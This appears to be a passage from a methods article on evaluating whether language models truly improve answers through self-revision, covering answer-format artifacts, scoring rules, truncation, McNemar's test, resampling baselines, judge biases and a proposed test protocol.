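In an exploratory test with the early prompts, the researchers added "Therefore, my final answer is" to Qwen3.5-4B's unreadable GSM8K replies. This produced the right answer in 63.5% of cases, compared with 19.2% for two rounds of revision. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, however, revision recovered more answers than the added phrase, so it may have done more than repair the format on those benchmarks.

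Larger models can have the same problem. Tencent's Hy3 gained 27.5 points on MMLU after revision, but the program could not read 49% of its first answers, and none of its readable answers changed. A published answer format can also cause problems with a new model. One earlier protocol has models put the answer between pairs of hash marks, which Qwen models also use for headings. When Chen, Qu and Wang ran it on Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.2%, although the part of the change due to answer content was slightly positive.

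### A rule that keeps every answer

The rule for choosing the final answer can also produce a misleading result. In Zhang's GSM8K test, OLMo-3-7B got 533 of 1,319 problems right both before and after revision, with no answers corrected or spoiled. Zhang prompted the model to treat its previous answer as the default and to reply KEEP or CHANGE. The model replied KEEP 869 times and the program recorded another 432 KEEPs by default, so 1,301 answers stayed the same. For the other 18 problems, the program took the answer directly from the second reply, which didn't change the score either.

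The harm rate of zero is weaker evidence than usual that the model can recognise its right answers, because the program made a third of the decisions. The recovery rate of zero is still informative about the model. Only 533 of its first answers were right, so at least 336 of its 869 explicit KEEPs preserved wrong ones.

The same replies from OLMo-3.1-32B count as a small gain or a loss of about 20 points, depending on the scoring rule. Its first answers scored 47.5%. After revision, it scored 48.6% under the KEEP/CHANGE rule, but only 26.8% when the program took answers directly from the second replies. Direct scoring may penalise replies that contain KEEP but don't repeat the answer, while defaulting to KEEP hides replies that the program couldn't interpret.

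### Unfinished work and chance

Zhang let Phi-4-reasoning-plus reason for up to 1,024 tokens, then added "Final Answer:" and allowed eight more tokens. On GSM8K, 650 of the 1,319 first traces (49%) and 546 of the revised traces (41%) reached the 1,024-token limit. Some wrong first answers may therefore be guesses from unfinished calculations, and some recoveries may come from the extra 1,024 tokens. A better test would set a limit that nearly all traces fit within, or report results separately for problems where both traces finished.

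The model went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, a change small enough to be chance. It repaired 27 answers and spoiled 31. McNemar's test asks how surprising such a split would be if repairs and spoiled answers were equally likely. It uses only these two counts, *b* and *c*, because answers that stay right or stay wrong don't affect the difference:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(27-31)^2}{58} \approx 0.28$$

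This corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.60, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 60% of the time. (An exact calculation, treating the 58 changes as coin tosses, gives about 0.69.) Revision could still have had an effect, because the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 1.4 percentage points to a gain of about 0.8.

By comparison, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers on BoolQ and changed 159 right answers to wrong ones. The statistic is 4.87 and *p* is about 0.03, so chance is a less likely explanation for its 1.1-point loss. But Zhang tested 28 models on BoolQ, and even if revision had no effect on any of them, one or two would probably have a *p*-value below 0.05.

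A low *p*-value also does not explain why answers improved. Qwen3.5-9B's 14.5-point gain on MMLU is far too large to be chance, but most of it came from answers becoming readable.

### Trying again without reflecting

A model can also repair wrong answers without reflection, just by trying again. Suppose it has an 80% chance of solving each of 50 problems and a 20% chance of solving each of another 50. On average, its first attempts will get 50 right and 50 wrong. If it then tries every problem again without seeing its first answers, it will repair 16 of the 50 wrong answers on average, a recovery rate of 32%.

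It will also change 16 right answers to wrong ones on average, so accuracy stays the same. On a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, the probability of changing a wrong answer to a right one is *p*(1 − *p*), and so is the probability of changing a right answer to a wrong one.

This helps interpret the gains Stav and colleagues found, since they did not compare revision with repeated sampling. Fresh attempts with the same prompt and settings would not explain DeepSeek V3.1's results on SAT problems, where revision corrected far more answers than it spoiled. But the experiment can't show whether revision was a better use of the tokens than making several attempts and checking each one.

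Making several attempts raises accuracy when there is a way to choose among them, such as a majority vote or a software test. A revision method therefore has to beat repeated sampling using the same amount of compute to show that reflection itself helps. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven methods with a majority vote over independent answers, matched to each method by the number of tokens generated. It used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 problems from each of two maths tests.

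No method reliably beat voting in any of 36 comparisons. Methods did significantly worse than voting in ten, though only two of these differences remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On MATH-500, the largest model scored 66.7% with Self-Refine, using 2,627 tokens per problem. It scored 73.0% with voting, using the same number of tokens, and 66.7% with a single unrevised answer, using 543. In five of the six combinations of model and test, Self-Refine produced exactly as many right answers as a single attempt.

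Mirzaei also tested Reflexion, a method in which the model reflects and tries again only if it judges its answer wrong. The smallest model judged every answer correct, so it never reflected or tried again. It still scored 3.9 points above the equal-cost baseline on GSM8K. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but someone who saw only the scores could have attributed it to reflection.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran a similar comparison on 378 programming tasks. When a program failed its tests, the model had up to eight more attempts. In one condition, it saw only the original task each time. In others, it saw its failed program and the test results, and in some of these it was also told to diagnose the failure in writing first.

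| Qwen2.5-Coder model | First attempt | Fresh attempts | With test results | With test results and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 77.8% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | 70.9% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The smallest model scored 12.2 points higher after seeing the test results than on its first attempt, but 6.1 points lower than it did with fresh attempts. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with reflection than with fresh attempts, but the difference wasn't significant and reflection used 2.5 times as many tokens.

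The fresh attempts in this kind of control need a temperature above zero, or the model would write the same program every time. Each run ended once an answer passed, as in the early experiments with answer keys, so there is no harm rate. The models are all small, and the largest did almost as well when looking back at earlier attempts as when starting fresh, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

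### Judges and reflective wording

Researchers often use another language model to judge answers that a program can't check, or to count the revisions in a trace. Kou and colleagues compared two such judges with a panel of human annotators on 60 sentences, some from OLMo-3's base model and some from late in its RL run. They weighted the sentences to represent the full traces, then estimated the share that revised something.

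| Source of labels | Base model | Late in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Revisions halved according to the Qwen judge's labels but became about 12 times as common according to the human panel's. The judge still agreed fairly well with the panel on individual sentences (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Its errors reversed the trend because they were concentrated in the base model's text, where it labeled far too many sentences as revisions. The size of the increase in the panel's labels is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 15.9% figure runs from 4.4% to 36.0%.

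The two judges also gave different results in another of the paper's experiments. Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after a correct step and let the RL-trained model continue. "Wait," led to a revision more often than "Next," did, by about 15 percentage points according to the Qwen judge's labels and about 6 points according to the other judge's. Kou and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the Qwen judge detected only 27% of the revisions that human annotators had identified in this kind of text.

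Judges that score quality may also respond to signs of revision. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) call it "refinement-aware bias" when a judge changes its score after learning that an answer has been refined. In their illustration, a refined answer gets 7 points on its own and 8 when the judge also sees the original. They built a set of 500 questions to test for this bias.

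Two papers test reflective wording more directly. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) placed "wait, let me think about it" between two answers and found that reasoning models became significantly more likely to prefer the second. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test with "let me think" and suggests that models may reward the appearance of reasoning over its validity. Answer order also matters. On one set of paired responses, DeepSeek-R1 chose the better response 60% of the time when it came first and 85% when it came second. A judge that always sees the revised answer second may therefore favour it for its position alone.

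Signs of careful work can make a judge harsher as well as more generous. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check another model's work on 19 compliance tasks and varied how much detail they saw about the steps taken. More detail made some of the models more likely to reject correct work. Since the bias can go either way, hiding the wording that signals care is safer than applying a fixed correction to the judge's scores.

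### A test protocol

These steps would separate functional revision from most of the effects above on tasks with known answers.

1. Save both answers in full, along with the number of tokens in each reply and whether it reached the length limit. Choose the answer format, the length limit and the rule for selecting the final answer before running the test.

2. Score the answers blind to wording. A program should compare only the final answers with the key and count unreadable ones separately. If there are more than a few of these, repeat the scoring with a method that forces a readable answer from the saved text. If the task needs a judge, remove the reflective wording, randomise the order of the answers and don't say which one is revised. Compare a sample of the judge's labels with human labels for every version of the model.

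3. Report all four transitions as counts, including how many involve an unreadable answer. Give the recovery and harm rates, and use McNemar's test to check whether the difference between repairs and spoiled answers could be chance. Small tests miss small effects: with 150 problems, Mirzaei could typically detect only differences of about five or six points.

4. Add the resampling control. Give the model the original question again, without its first answer or any request to reflect, and sample at a temperature above zero. If revision uses more tokens than one fresh attempt, spend the difference on further attempts and take a majority vote. If software tests decide when revision stops, use the same tests to choose among the fresh attempts.

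5. Vary the prompt while keeping the first answers fixed. Include a neutral request, one that encourages the model to keep its answer and one that encourages it to change. If the recovery and harm rates rise and fall together, the prompt is probably affecting the model's willingness to change more than its ability to find errors.

6. Compare versions with the markers removed. Stop the model just after a "wait", delete the word or replace it with a neutral one such as "next", and let the model continue from each version. Do this after both right and wrong candidate answers, and record whether the model still checks its work. If it recovers equally often without the marker, the word itself wasn't responsible for the repairs, though the checking may have been.
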